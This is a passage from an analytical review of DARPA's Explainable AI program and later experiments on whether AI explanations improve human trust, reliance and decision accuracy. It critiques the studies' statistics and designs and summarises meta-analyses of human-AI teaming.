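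The car deserves more trust than before only if a passenger is watching the road and can advise it in time. The advice "the light is red" supplies the fact that the car missed, and without that advice the car still misses red lights in the rain. One rating of "this driving system" can't show whether the judges trusted the car with such advice or on its own. The judges also never had to choose between letting the car drive, advising it and braking, so the study didn't observe reliance.

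### Inaccurate explanations and too little trust

The Dallas team, working with researchers at the University of Florida, built an AI that answers questions about cooking videos, such as whether a person cut an orange on a plate. Its explanations mark the relevant parts of the video and show how strongly the AI detected each action, object and location.

Such explanations can be wrong about the AI. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of such errors on 160 Mechanical Turk workers, who each answered 20 yes-or-no questions. One group had no AI, a second saw only the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers with the AI's real explanations. The fourth group instead saw explanations that the researchers had taken from other questions, so they didn't fit. Everyone who saw the AI's answers saw the same ones, and 16 of the 20 were right.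 Workers learned the correct answer after each question.

People who saw the real explanations worked faster and made significantly fewer errors than people who saw only the AI's answers or had no AI. People who saw the mismatched explanations made more errors than either of those groups, even though the AI was right 80% of the time.

The people with mismatched explanations also worked faster than people without explanations, and they agreed with the AI less often than the other groups did. When a question has only two answers, a group that agrees with the AI less and also makes more errors must be rejecting more of its right answers. Nourani and colleagues concluded that these people had relied on the AI too little rather than too much. They suggested that people had either lost confidence in the AI and quickly dismissed its answers, or stopped making an effort.

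People who saw the real explanations agreed with the AI more and made fewer errors, so they must have followed more of its right answers. Nourani and colleagues also inferred that the explanations helped people spot the AI's errors. The reported differences don't establish this, because people could agree more and make fewer errors just by following more of the right answers, even if they caught no more of the AI's four wrong answers.

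Trust ratings would have missed this harm, because the groups' final estimates of the AI's accuracy did not differ significantly, even though one group had been rejecting right answers. Similarly, *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), a study outside the program, found that people's behavior while supervising a robot showed changes in trust that their survey answers did not. The effect of the explanation also faded after people had watched the robot several times. For reasons like these, *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends measuring trust with both a rating scale and a record of behavior.

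The mismatched explanations were fairly easy to recognize as bad, and workers rated them as less helpful than the real ones. An explanation that seemed to support a wrong answer would be more dangerous. For example, the AI might say that someone cut an orange and highlight the moment when they cut a lemon, which a hurried viewer could take as confirmation. The experiment did not compare people's responses to convincing and unconvincing explanations of wrong answers, so its finding of too little trust may not apply to plausible errors.

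### First impressions

People's early experience with an AI can also distort their trust in it. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) studied this with 110 university students and a later version of the cooking-video task. The students checked whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". They could search 30 videos with the AI, which separated the videos that matched the search from those that didn't.

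Four of the rules involved things the AI recognized reliably, such as carrots. Another four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. About half of the students started with the AI's strengths and the others with its weaknesses. In each group, about half saw explanations.

Students who saw the AI's strengths first made significantly more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first, although everyone checked the same rules. But the students who saw weaknesses first underestimated how well the AI recognized the things it was good at. Psychologists call this anchoring, where early information influences later judgments too much. The effect was modest, with the order of the rules accounting for about 6% of the variation in errors.

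Nourani and colleagues attributed the extra errors to over-reliance. This is plausible because students who saw the AI's strengths first also reported using its explanations more. But over-reliance was inferred rather than measured directly, since the study didn't report how often students accepted wrong search results.

Explanations did not correct the anchoring. They made no significant difference to students' errors or to their estimates of the AI's accuracy. When students predicted whether the AI would match certain pictures to a search, they were right 60% of the time both with and without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. But students who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions.

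First impressions may matter more for DARPA's intended users, who were experts in their subject. Nourani and colleagues cited earlier work in which people who knew the subject trusted an AI less after a bad first impression, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of its answers. An analyst might ignore a useful system for a long time if its first ten reports happen to be false alarms.

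An organization can control users' first impression of the AI by choosing which cases to use in training. Nourani and colleagues suggested showing mostly the AI's strengths at first, with occasional errors and explanations of why they happened. That might avoid both problems, but they did not test it. If users' mistakes would have serious consequences, their results better support showing the AI's weaknesses early, even though people will then use the AI less.

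### Why an explanation can lead to too much trust

People may take an explanation as a sign of competence, since a person who can give reasons for a decision usually knows more than one who can't. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, describes several studies in which people trusted an AI more because it gave an explanation, whatever the explanation said. Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent misplaced trust. In one study from the survey, AI experts and novices both put unwarranted faith in numbers.

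The UCLA result fits this account, since ratings rose although the robot performed no better. But the written summary did not raise trust in the robot, and the mismatched explanations made people agree less with the cooking-video AI. So in these studies, having an explanation was not enough by itself, and people responded to what it contained, at least when it was visibly poor.

The amount of detail may matter too. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani and colleagues described an earlier experiment with a medical decision aid. More detailed explanations increased trust but led people to over-rely on the aid, while less detailed ones led them to rely too much on themselves. A longer explanation may look like better evidence even if it doesn't make the answer easier to check.

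Checking an explanation also takes effort. To test whether a highlighted part of a video supports the AI's answer, a user has to watch it, think about it and perhaps watch the rest of the video. Accepting the answer because it came with an explanation is quicker. The 2024 survey links this to a psychological theory that distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slower, analytical thinking. Explanations improve decisions only if people analyze them, which many people don't do.

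In the kitchen-rules experiment, students with explanations made significantly fewer searches for each rule. They may have searched more efficiently or checked less, and the result doesn't show which, because their error rate was about the same as the other students'. People can also save effort by relying on the AI too little, as did those who saw mismatched explanations and saved time by dismissing the AI too quickly.

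Explanations can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied this outside the program with 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers. Participants used explanations of single decisions to work out how an AI behaved in general. After the researchers tested their understanding, they felt they understood the AI less well. The students in the kitchen-rules experiment were similarly overconfident. An operator who has never had to predict the AI's behavior may not discover that they overestimate their understanding until the AI fails.

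### Can explanations lower unwarranted trust?

Supporters of explainable AI can reply that good explanations should sometimes reduce trust. If an explanation shows that an AI reached its answer for a bad reason, a sensible user will be more careful with the AI. Texas A&M's team, working with the University of Florida, reported this effect in a study of fake news.

For *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), Mohseni, Yang and colleagues recruited 220 Mechanical Turk workers and analyzed data from 201. Each worker reviewed news stories, half of them fake, until they had shared 12 that they believed were true. They could also report a story as fake or skip it. Most groups could click to see an AI's prediction of whether the story was true. The researchers arranged the stories so that the AI was correct on three out of every four.

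One group saw the AI's predictions without explanations. Another saw a heat map of the words that most influenced the AI. A third saw how much weight the AI gave to each related article and its source, and a fourth saw all the explanations. At the end, workers estimated how often the AI had been right.

| Explanation | Estimated accuracy of the AI | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | about 70% |
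| Heat map of words | 46% | 51% |
| Articles and sources | 59% | about 70% |
| All of these | 50% | about 70% |

People with the heat map agreed with the AI significantly less than every other group did (*p* < 0.001). When asked how the AI reasoned, 64% of them correctly mentioned keywords, compared with 18% of people who saw no explanation. Mohseni and colleagues concluded that people with the heat map saw that the AI judged stories by their words, found this unconvincing and appropriately avoided trusting it too much.

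However, the AI was right 75% of the time, and every group's average estimate of its accuracy was below 60%, even without explanations. The heat map group's estimate was the furthest off, though not significantly different from that of the group without explanations. Someone who agreed with the AI exactly when it was right would have agreed about 75% of the time, so agreeing 51% of the time looks more like too little trust than a correction of too much trust.

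The agreement figure is also ambiguous, because the researchers seem to have counted people as agreeing only if they opened the AI's prediction and made the same choice. People with the heat map engaged with the AI less than people who saw all the explanations (*p* = 0.034). Some of the low agreement may therefore come from people who ignored the AI rather than people who looked at its answer and rejected it.

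The study doesn't show whether the heat map group's distrust led to better decisions, because the researchers did not report what percentage of the stories that group shared were true. Among people who had all the explanations, 75% of shared stories were true, compared with 68% among people without any AI, a difference at the edge of significance (*p* = 0.050). Adding explanations to the AI's predictions made no significant difference to this percentage.

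Mohseni and colleagues have a reasonable defense. An AI that judges news by its words may do badly with satire or an unfamiliar topic, and the researchers had set its 75% accuracy for the experiment. People who distrusted the AI because of its method might do better than others with different news. To test this, researchers could include stories on which keywords mislead the AI. If the heat map worked as intended, people who saw it would reject the AI's answers on those stories and still accept most of the others. In the version they published in 2021, Mohseni and colleagues concluded more cautiously that people adjusted their trust to "their perceptions of model limitations", and those perceptions can be wrong.

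The team also tracked how trust changed during the task. In *Trust Evolution Over Time in Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020), 160 workers estimated the AI's accuracy one third and two thirds of the way through, and again at the end. The estimate rose and then fell for 36% of them, including most of those who saw the heat map. The researchers described this group as having trusted the AI too much at first. Throughout the task, another 24% gained trust and 21% lost it.

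Some of those people may have corrected a mistaken first impression. But the researchers sorted people by whether their estimates rose or fell, without comparing the estimates with the AI's accuracy. Someone whose estimate went from 40% to 60% and back to 50% would count as having trusted the AI too much, although 60% was still too low. The paper gives the AI's accuracy as 66.6%, but an AI that makes one error after every three right answers is correct 75% of the time.

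Robot experiments outside the program support the reply better. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), people worked with a robot that searched buildings and reported whether they were safe. One version was always right, while another had a faulty camera and missed dangers it could detect only by sight. Some robots also reported their confidence or what their sensors had picked up. With the faulty robot, better explanations were associated with better decisions. A report listing what the other sensors found, for instance, could remind the user that nothing has ruled out a visible danger.

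A similar experiment had a seemingly opposite result. Explanations increased people's trust in a robot when its ability was low and had no significant effect when its ability was high, according to *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems. People may have trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations let them see when to overrule it, which would be a good reason to want it on the team. If they simply obeyed it more often, that would be a bad result and the opposite of what DARPA wanted.

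The form of an explanation may also affect how carefully people check the AI's answer. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a study in which people thought aloud while using an AI. They anchored on charts of the features that had influenced its answer. Examples of similar cases did not have this effect and led them to assess the answer more carefully. The paper also describes evidence that people relied too much on an AI's confidence score when they saw it alone, but not when they had made their own prediction first. An analyst who has already written down "false alarm" can compare that with the AI's answer, and a disagreement is a specific reason to check the explanation.

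## How strong is the evidence behind the program's conclusions?

In July 2021, as the program was ending, Turek summed up its user studies in six "key takeaways" on a single slide:

1. Users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions over systems that only give decisions.
2. Explanations improve task performance only if the task is difficult enough.
3. Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable for edge cases (rare or unusual situations).
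4. The mental effort of interpreting explanations can hinder performance.
5. Measures can change over time.
6. Advisability improves trust significantly beyond explanations alone.

The list leaves out the program's main goals. It doesn't claim that explanations gave users better mental models or helped them rely on the AI only when it was right. The sixth takeaway covers only whether trust increases. The managers may have had other evidence that they left off the slide for lack of room. But the published studies offer only indirect evidence about appropriate reliance, so a claim about it would have had little support.

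### The report behind the slide

The slide credits a "Phase 1 Evaluations Report" of May 16, 2019, by Ben Glickenhaus and Justin Karneeb of Knexus Research and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory. The report does not appear to be public. In the conference talk *DARPA's explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) program*, Gunning (2019) promised highlights from the first-phase evaluations, but a manager's highlights cannot replace a full account that includes the failures.

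XAITK, the online collection of the program's software and papers, includes the IHMC team's technical reports but has no entry for the evaluators' report or for the grades that the teams' studies received under the Explanation Scoring System (ESS). The grades don't appear to be public elsewhere. With them, outsiders could see which studies the government's own graders considered sound.

Readers therefore can't trace a takeaway to particular experiments, and the dates make this harder. The report covers the fall 2018 evaluations, but UC Berkeley published its advisability study in 2020, and Rutgers published its large experiment with photographs in 2021. Either the evaluators had seen early versions of this work, or someone revised the list after 2019.

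### Grading the takeaways

The teams' published studies support the six claims very unevenly.

| Takeaway | Published support |
|---|---|
| Mental effort can hinder performance | Good |
| Measures can change over time | Good, for a very modest claim |
| Explanations help more when the AI is wrong | Moderate, but little on edge cases |
| The task must be difficult enough | Weak to moderate |
| Users prefer explanations | Weak |
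| Advisability adds trust | Very weak |

Four teams found that explanations required effort from users, in quite different tasks: Oregon State's tank game, Texas A&M's news checking, Kitware's image searches and SRI's visual question answering. The claim is only that explanations can have this effect, so one clear case would be enough to support it. The teams measured effort in different ways, from a workload questionnaire to seconds per search, so it is still unclear how much explanation is too much.

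The takeaway that measures can change over time needs little proof. Texas A&M's news reviewers, for example, revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy during the task. The takeaway would be more useful if it specified which measures rise or fall and how long they take to settle.

The best evidence that explanations help more when the AI is wrong comes from Rutgers, although part of the effect there was a general increase in suspicion. SRI's experiment on visual question answering is less decisive. The gain from explanations was significant when the AI was wrong and just short of significant when it was right, but showing that the two gains differ requires a direct test of the difference. Chandrasekaran's related study found no significant benefit from explanations.

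The second half of the takeaway, about edge cases, has hardly any support. These studies sorted cases by whether the AI was right, not by how unusual they were, and an AI can be wrong about an ordinary photograph. Charles River's AI failed in unusual circumstances, but the researchers made these come up often.

The claim that explanations help more on harder tasks is partly true by arithmetic. If 95% of people succeed without an explanation, no explanation can raise the success rate by more than 5 percentage points. Results from SRI's guessing game and Kitware's image searches are also consistent with it, though Kitware's evidence was weak. A proper test would define easy and hard versions of the same task in advance and compare how much explanations help in each.

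Users probably do prefer explanations in many settings, but the published evidence is limited. The results of Kitware's survey were contradictory. SRI's players gave up points to get explanations, which is more convincing than a survey answer, but there were only six teams. Preference is also a poor guide to usefulness, since the people in SRI's question-answering experiment who liked the explanations most were worse at predicting errors.

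The takeaway about advisability has the least support, though it is the only one that uses the word "significantly". The evidence for it is 20 people's ratings of UC Berkeley's self-driving car, with no reported statistical test.

### Why the results don't add up to one answer

SRI counted games won, Rutgers counted correct predictions, and UCLA asked for trust ratings. Their results can't meaningfully be averaged into a single figure for how much explanations help, or used to rank the teams. Statisticians can convert such results to a common scale, based on how much individuals differ from one another, but the average would still mix trust with performance.

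The program's results on machine accuracy are much easier to compare. Turek reported that Guided Zoom, a UC Berkeley technique that checks whether an image classifier is using the right evidence, raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird pictures and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Another laboratory can run its own method on the same pictures and compare the accuracy, whereas the user studies had no equivalent shared test set.

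Even studies that all ask people to predict an AI's behavior may be hard to compare. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Oregon State's experiments, warned that the traditional ways of scoring these predictions can mislead. Right-or-wrong scoring gives the same zero to someone who names the agent's close second choice and someone who names its worst option. In a study with 69 participants, they instead tried a measure called "Loss in Value" to learn which people an explanation served well and when.

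### Who took part, and in what

Most of the program's participants were unsupervised, and many of them took part online. They were very different from the intended users listed in Turek's slides, who were service members, commanders, subject experts who test systems before use, AI developers, and regulators. Among the studies of expert users, the closest match was Rutgers's study of collapsed lungs, which the slides describe as a common battlefield injury. It had only eight participants.

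Findings from online workers still provide some evidence about experts, because both groups share problems such as limited attention. But an expert notices different things in an explanation and may already know most of what it contains. The stakes also differ, since a worker who accepts a wrong answer about a cooking video loses very little.

Many of the tasks were games or simplified problems. This made the experiments easier to interpret, but an analyst's AI is unlikely to have weaknesses as simple as the ones Charles River planted.

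The sessions were also short, typically an hour or two among the teams that reported a length. An analyst might use the same system for months, and a single session can't show whether the benefit of explanations would grow with practice or shrink as the analyst stopped reading them.

The teams that built the AI and designed its explanations also chose the tasks, ran the tests and analyzed the results. They had a reason to want good results, since DARPA could extend their funding, as it did for Oregon State. The Naval Research Laboratory's grading was a partial check on this, and some teams were candid about poor results. PARC reported that its explanations barely improved predictions, and Charles River published a paper about an agent it could not explain. Unpublished results are harder to assess. Even the Rutgers experiment, one of the largest, accounted for only about 5% of the program's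 participants, so the total must include many other experiments.

Testing several hypotheses at once creates a further problem. If explanations make no difference, a single test at the usual threshold of 0.05 still has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. For *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one such false alarm is:

*1 − 0.95ᵏ*

Ten independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive when there are no real effects. UCLA's five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, but these overlap, so the chance in that study would be somewhat lower. A simple and rather strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005. At that threshold, UCLA's gains in trust (*p* = 0.019 and 0.027) are no longer significant, but its gains in prediction (*p* = 0.002 and 0.004) still are.

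### Criticism from the program's own psychologists

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the people DARPA had hired to advise the teams. William Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists these advisers as himself, Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller. Clancey had worked on MYCIN, an early medical expert system whose developers used its explanations every day to refine its diagnostic models. In a panel talk midway through the program, he noted that the teams were creating new methods of generating explanations, but asked whether the explanations were understandable and useful (Clancey, 2019).

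Clancey and Hoffman (2021), in *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared the program with earlier work on intelligent tutoring systems, which adapt their teaching to what a student knows. They argued that researchers had already learned a great deal from this work about explanation and many of its difficulties, and that explainable AI could borrow its methods. The comparison is apt because a correct explanation, whether from a tutor or an AI, succeeds only if the student or operator can then do something new.

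The fullest list of complaints appeared after the program ended, in *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* (2022). Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues were addressing military procurement in general, but several of their recommendations apply closely to the program. They objected to evaluations that use only Mechanical Turk workers and to artificial "toy" problems, whose results may not carry over to real operations. They complained that developers put themselves in the user's place and assume what the user needs, and recommended that specialists study the work itself before a program begins. They observed that performer teams in one program drew their graphs in different styles, which made the results harder to compare.

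They also recommend a "premortem", in which the development team imagines reasons the project might fail. It can take less than an hour. A premortem might have revealed the missing comparison group in Charles River's StarCraft II study.

In the slides accompanying *Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, Hoffman (2022) described a web search for reports on explanation and explainability from the years of the program. Only 28 reports contained examples of machine-generated explanations. Only six both compared types of explanation and measured how well people performed together with the AI, for example by correct decisions or time taken. Hoffman also listed common faults: missing controls, samples that were far too small or far too large, too many questionnaires per participant, and reliance on "marginal significance".

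The slides are an experienced insider's testimony rather than an audit. They don't identify which studies had each fault or separate the program's work from other research. The critics also did some of the same things they criticized. For example, IHMC's test of its own satisfaction scale used eight raters and produced a marginally significant result. The recommendation to involve cognitive specialists from the start may be right, but it would create work for the authors' own profession.

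The program still looks better than much of the field, where researchers often skip tests on people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed more than 18,000 papers to find out how often this happens. The largest of three earlier reviews covered 300.

### The managers' case for variety

The program's managers defended the variety that makes the results hard to combine. They expected to learn more from it than from a single contest. According to the program's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the strategy was to produce a "portfolio of methods" for future developers, with a library of software modules as the final delivery.

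Studying different tasks had advantages. If every team had studied systems that answer questions about photographs, nobody would have discovered that the Amidar agent had memorized its moves, or learned that explanations of past drone flights do little to prepare people for new ones. The conclusion about mental effort is convincing largely because it holds across such different tasks.

Teams working on subjects as different as cooking and collapsed lungs could still have used the same measures. If their AI gave answers or recommendations, they could have reported how often users followed the right ones and how often they followed the wrong ones. DARPA could have required this without giving every team the same test. The evaluators gave the teams a shared template, which Gunning and Aha described, but its categories were broad. For example, "user task performance" covers both points scored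 in a game and pictures found in an archive.

Stumpf and colleagues addressed this problem in their 2025 seminar by working on reusable experiment designs. With such a design, one team could study drones and another could study X-rays without each inventing a new experiment. Outside groups could also repeat studies more easily, which would help with the problem of teams testing their own systems.

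### Realistic studies or quick ones?

The psychologists wanted evaluations to be more realistic, but also smaller and faster. Hoffman and colleagues described a meeting about a new military technology at which a senior official said the armed forces had lost enthusiasm for experiments because too many had been expensive and slow, and the data were obsolete by the time they arrived. In *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in empirically evaluating human–AI work systems* (2023), Klein, Hoffman and colleagues argued that testing a prototype can't require a long series of large, complex experiments. The team's earlier technical report, *Requirements for the Empirical Assessment of Human-AI Work Systems*, set out 15 requirements for leaner studies.

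Realistic evaluations have wide support. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) observed that AI developers keep relearning what goes wrong when they ignore the setting in which people will use a system. It recommended field observations and interviews with people who do the work. Researchers turn to online workers partly because those people are scarce and busy. Real work also varies more than a laboratory task, which makes the effect of an explanation harder to detect.

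Hoffman and colleagues thought a study with ten participants could be enough. If it finds no clear gain, they wrote, "something is very wrong with the system design". Whether that is true depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose ten operators each work with and without explanations, and a researcher counts how many do better with them. By the usual standard, at least nine must improve for the result to be statistically significant. If explanations help 95% of operators and hinder the rest, the study will find a significant benefit about 91% of the time. If they help 70% and hinder the rest, it will do so only about 15% of the time, so the researcher will usually miss a real benefit.

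Most of the gains in the program were modest. Researchers would need roughly 1,400 games in each condition, or about 280 from each of ten players, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain like SRI's, from 64% to 69% of games won. Although such a small improvement may not be reason enough for an agency to buy a system, Hoffman and colleagues pointed out that saving one operator a single minute can matter immensely in some kinds of work.

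Rare errors are especially hard to study in small, realistic experiments. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and ten operators review 50 cases each, each operator will see about one error. Researchers can add errors deliberately, as Charles River did, but then the operators are no longer working with the AI they will use on the job and may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

Parts of the psychologists' advice are also in tension. In his slides, Hoffman criticizes missing controls and experiments that change two things at once, while the ten recommendations include avoiding complex designs with many control conditions. Both criticisms are fair, but fixing the first problem often means adding another group of participants, as it would have in UC Berkeley's study of advice.

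Hoffman and colleagues offered an older study as a model. In 1993, David Klinger and colleagues analyzed the work of operators on AWACS, an airborne radar and air defense aircraft. They found 40 problems with the workstation, such as needless demands on memory, and tested a redesign with 18 operators. The operators performed notably better with the redesign, even though they had about five hours to learn and use it, compared with hundreds of hours on the old version. The researchers had to test only the new version because they compared the results with archived data.

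This comparison with archived performance worked because the improvement was large enough to overcome a big disadvantage in practice. However, operators who know they are testing something new may try harder than the people in the archive did. A better screen layout also helps in nearly every case, whereas the effect of an explanation can depend on whether the AI is right, which an archive may not record.

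A sensible compromise would use quick online studies to eliminate poor designs and save the operators' time for the few that remain. DARPA's original plan for three levels of testing was roughly similar. The cost and pace of such studies remain a problem. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about randomized trials of people working with AI. The solutions they documented include standardized task libraries, which would spare each team from designing its own tasks, and evaluation infrastructure that tracks versions, so that a result can still be matched to a specific setup after the technology changes.

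## What have experiments since 2021 found?

Experiments since the program ended suggest that explanations usually make less difference than DARPA hoped. On average, people make slightly better decisions when an AI gives explanations than when the same AI gives none, but the studies least open to bias show no reliable difference. Newer measurements also show that people given explanations sometimes give up their own correct answers to follow an AI that is wrong, a danger the program's teams could only infer.

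### How much explanations add

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In all of them, people made decisions that were either right or wrong, such as sorting cases into categories. Haag put the results on a common scale called Hedges' *g*, which, apart from a correction for small samples, is:

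*g = (average score with explanations − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores typically differ from the average.

People who saw an AI's answers and explanations did much better than people with no AI (*g* = 0.52, from about 4,600 participants), but only slightly better than people who saw an AI's answers alone (*g* = 0.09, from about 7,700 participants). If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, these gains would be about 5 points and 1 point. Most of the benefit of an explainable AI therefore seems to come from its answers rather than its explanations.

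Even the smaller figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from a faulty method of assigning people to groups. The average gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk and 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the latter could be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

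An effect this small helps explain why the program's teams got such different results. An experiment would need about 1,900 people with explanations and 1,900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.09. Rutgers's large experiment had 631 people in 15 conditions. When studies are much too small to detect a typical effect reliably, some will find a benefit and others will find nothing, just by chance.

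Haag also found no type of explanation that was reliably better than the others. The average gain was 0.11 for explanations that show which features of a case influenced the AI, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences were not significant.

The meta-analysis left out experiments like those behind the program's more encouraging results, so it doesn't overturn them. Haag excluded studies in which people predicted an AI's answers, saw explanations only after a task, or worked both with and without explanations. These rules would exclude Rutgers's experiment with photographs, Charles River's with a StarCraft II scenario, and SRI's with a guessing game. Haag also couldn't test whether the benefit depends on the AI's accuracy, because most of the studies didn't report the necessary data. The claim that explanations help more when the AI is wrong could therefore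 still be true, even though the average gain is small.

### Comparing the team with the AI alone

Even when people do better with AI than alone, the AI might do better by itself. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared people working with AI to people alone and to AI alone, covering 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Their earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The table gives the average effect (*g*) in each.

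| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

All four results are statistically significant. AI helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The last figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers also measured how well the AI did alone.

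In one set of experiments described in the 2024 paper, an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were 55% accurate on the reviews, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI by itself. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

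If so, an explanation may do little for someone who doesn't know the subject well enough to judge it. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) reached a compatible conclusion from 44 articles on experts who used AI advice. They concluded that the expert and the AI must perform at similarly high levels for the combination to beat them both. DARPA's intended users knew their subject, so this finding is encouraging for them as long as the AI is about as good as they are.

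The two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues seem to give different results for explanations. In 2024 they found that explanations made no significant difference, and suggested that researchers pay more attention to how people and AI divide the work. In 2026 they found larger gains over people working alone in studies with explanations (*p* = 0.002), but called this analysis exploratory. It compares different studies, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests. Haag's estimate is better evidence because it compares people with and without explanations within the same experiments.

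The 2026 analysis also found that online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants (*p* < 0.001). Many of the program's participants were crowdworkers, so its results may understate how much AI can help professionals. But this finding is about AI help in general, so it doesn't show that professionals gain more from explanations.

For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The agents may have made mistakes that the researchers missed, but the overall pattern matches the 2024 results, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

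### Do people need to learn whether the AI was right?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues argued that these averages are discouraging partly because most experiments give people little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback, so participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback after each case.

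In studies that gave people explanations without feedback, people working with the AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.31). In studies that gave them explanations and feedback, they did better than either alone (*g* = 0.30). A person who learns the right answer can notice, for instance, that the AI is usually wrong when it gives confident explanations about pineapples, and trust the next one less.

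The second figure is much less certain than the first. It rests on 24 results, and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the studies compared participants who received feedback with participants who did not. Earlier evidence is mixed too. Accurate explanations helped the Dallas team's workers, who received feedback, but in Chandrasekaran's experiment explanations gave no benefit beyond that of feedback.

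Feedback is also hard to get in military work. An analyst who dismisses a report as a false alarm may never learn that it was a real threat. Training analysts on old cases with known answers could partly make up for this, provided the AI makes the same kinds of mistakes on new cases.

Some evidence suggests that explanations contain useful information that people don't use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two experiments, one on spotting deceptive texts and one on judging whether a text is positive or negative. It estimates that explanations could have raised people's accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over the AI's answers alone, if people had fully used what the explanations pointed to in the texts. People spotting deceptive texts did improve reliably with all three kinds of explanation, so some explanations can help even though the average gain across many studies is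 small.

### Explanations in fluent text

Most of the program's explanations were maps, charts or short statements. Large language models now let users ask about a decision in ordinary words and get a fluent reply. This meets a need the program's psychologists had identified.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested this on a task close to military work. An AI looks for cyberattacks on a drone's communications and raises alerts, which a person later reviews. They divided 57 people evenly into three groups. One group saw only the AI's verdicts. A second had a dashboard of charts showing, for example, which measurements had influenced a verdict and what would have changed it. The third could ask a chatbot that put the same information into words.

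Everyone reviewed the same 20 alerts, and the AI was right about 14 of them. The researchers recorded people's decisions before and after they used the interface. They chose alerts on which the AI's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, so that people would have to examine the explanations.

| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
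| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Adopted the AI's right answer after starting with a wrong one | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved people's decisions by much more than Haag's average. But even after asking questions, the chatbot group scored 71%, only one point more than they would have scored by accepting every AI verdict. The published averages imply that they followed at least 13 of the AI's 14 right verdicts and four or five of its six wrong ones.

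The gain therefore depended on the AI being right most of the time. If an enemy found a way to fool it more often, the same willingness to agree would lead people to make fewer correct decisions. This also limits the program's claim that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. Rutgers's explanations made people more suspicious of the AI, but these made them less likely to stand by a correct answer.

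The bottom row of the table is less certain than it looks because it counts only alerts that the AI got wrong and the person initially got right, at most six per person and probably fewer. The reported test results for reliance seem too strong for 57 people, perhaps because the analysis counted several measurements from each person separately. The tests compared all three groups at once, so they don't establish that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard.

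Participants' ratings did not reveal the problem. They rated the chatbot slightly above the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 against 3.90) and almost the same for trust (4.23 against 4.20). *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which also studied a chatbot that explains an AI's advice, similarly reports that people who trusted the AI more agreed with it more, but were less likely to keep their own correct answers when it was wrong. Feeling that they understood the AI better partly explained people's over-reliance.

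### Does the text match the AI's reasons?

A fluent explanation can also be wrong about the AI. In the drone study, a separate classifier raised the alerts, standard methods calculated which measurements had influenced it, and the chatbot's language model summarized the results. Either the calculation or the summary could be wrong.

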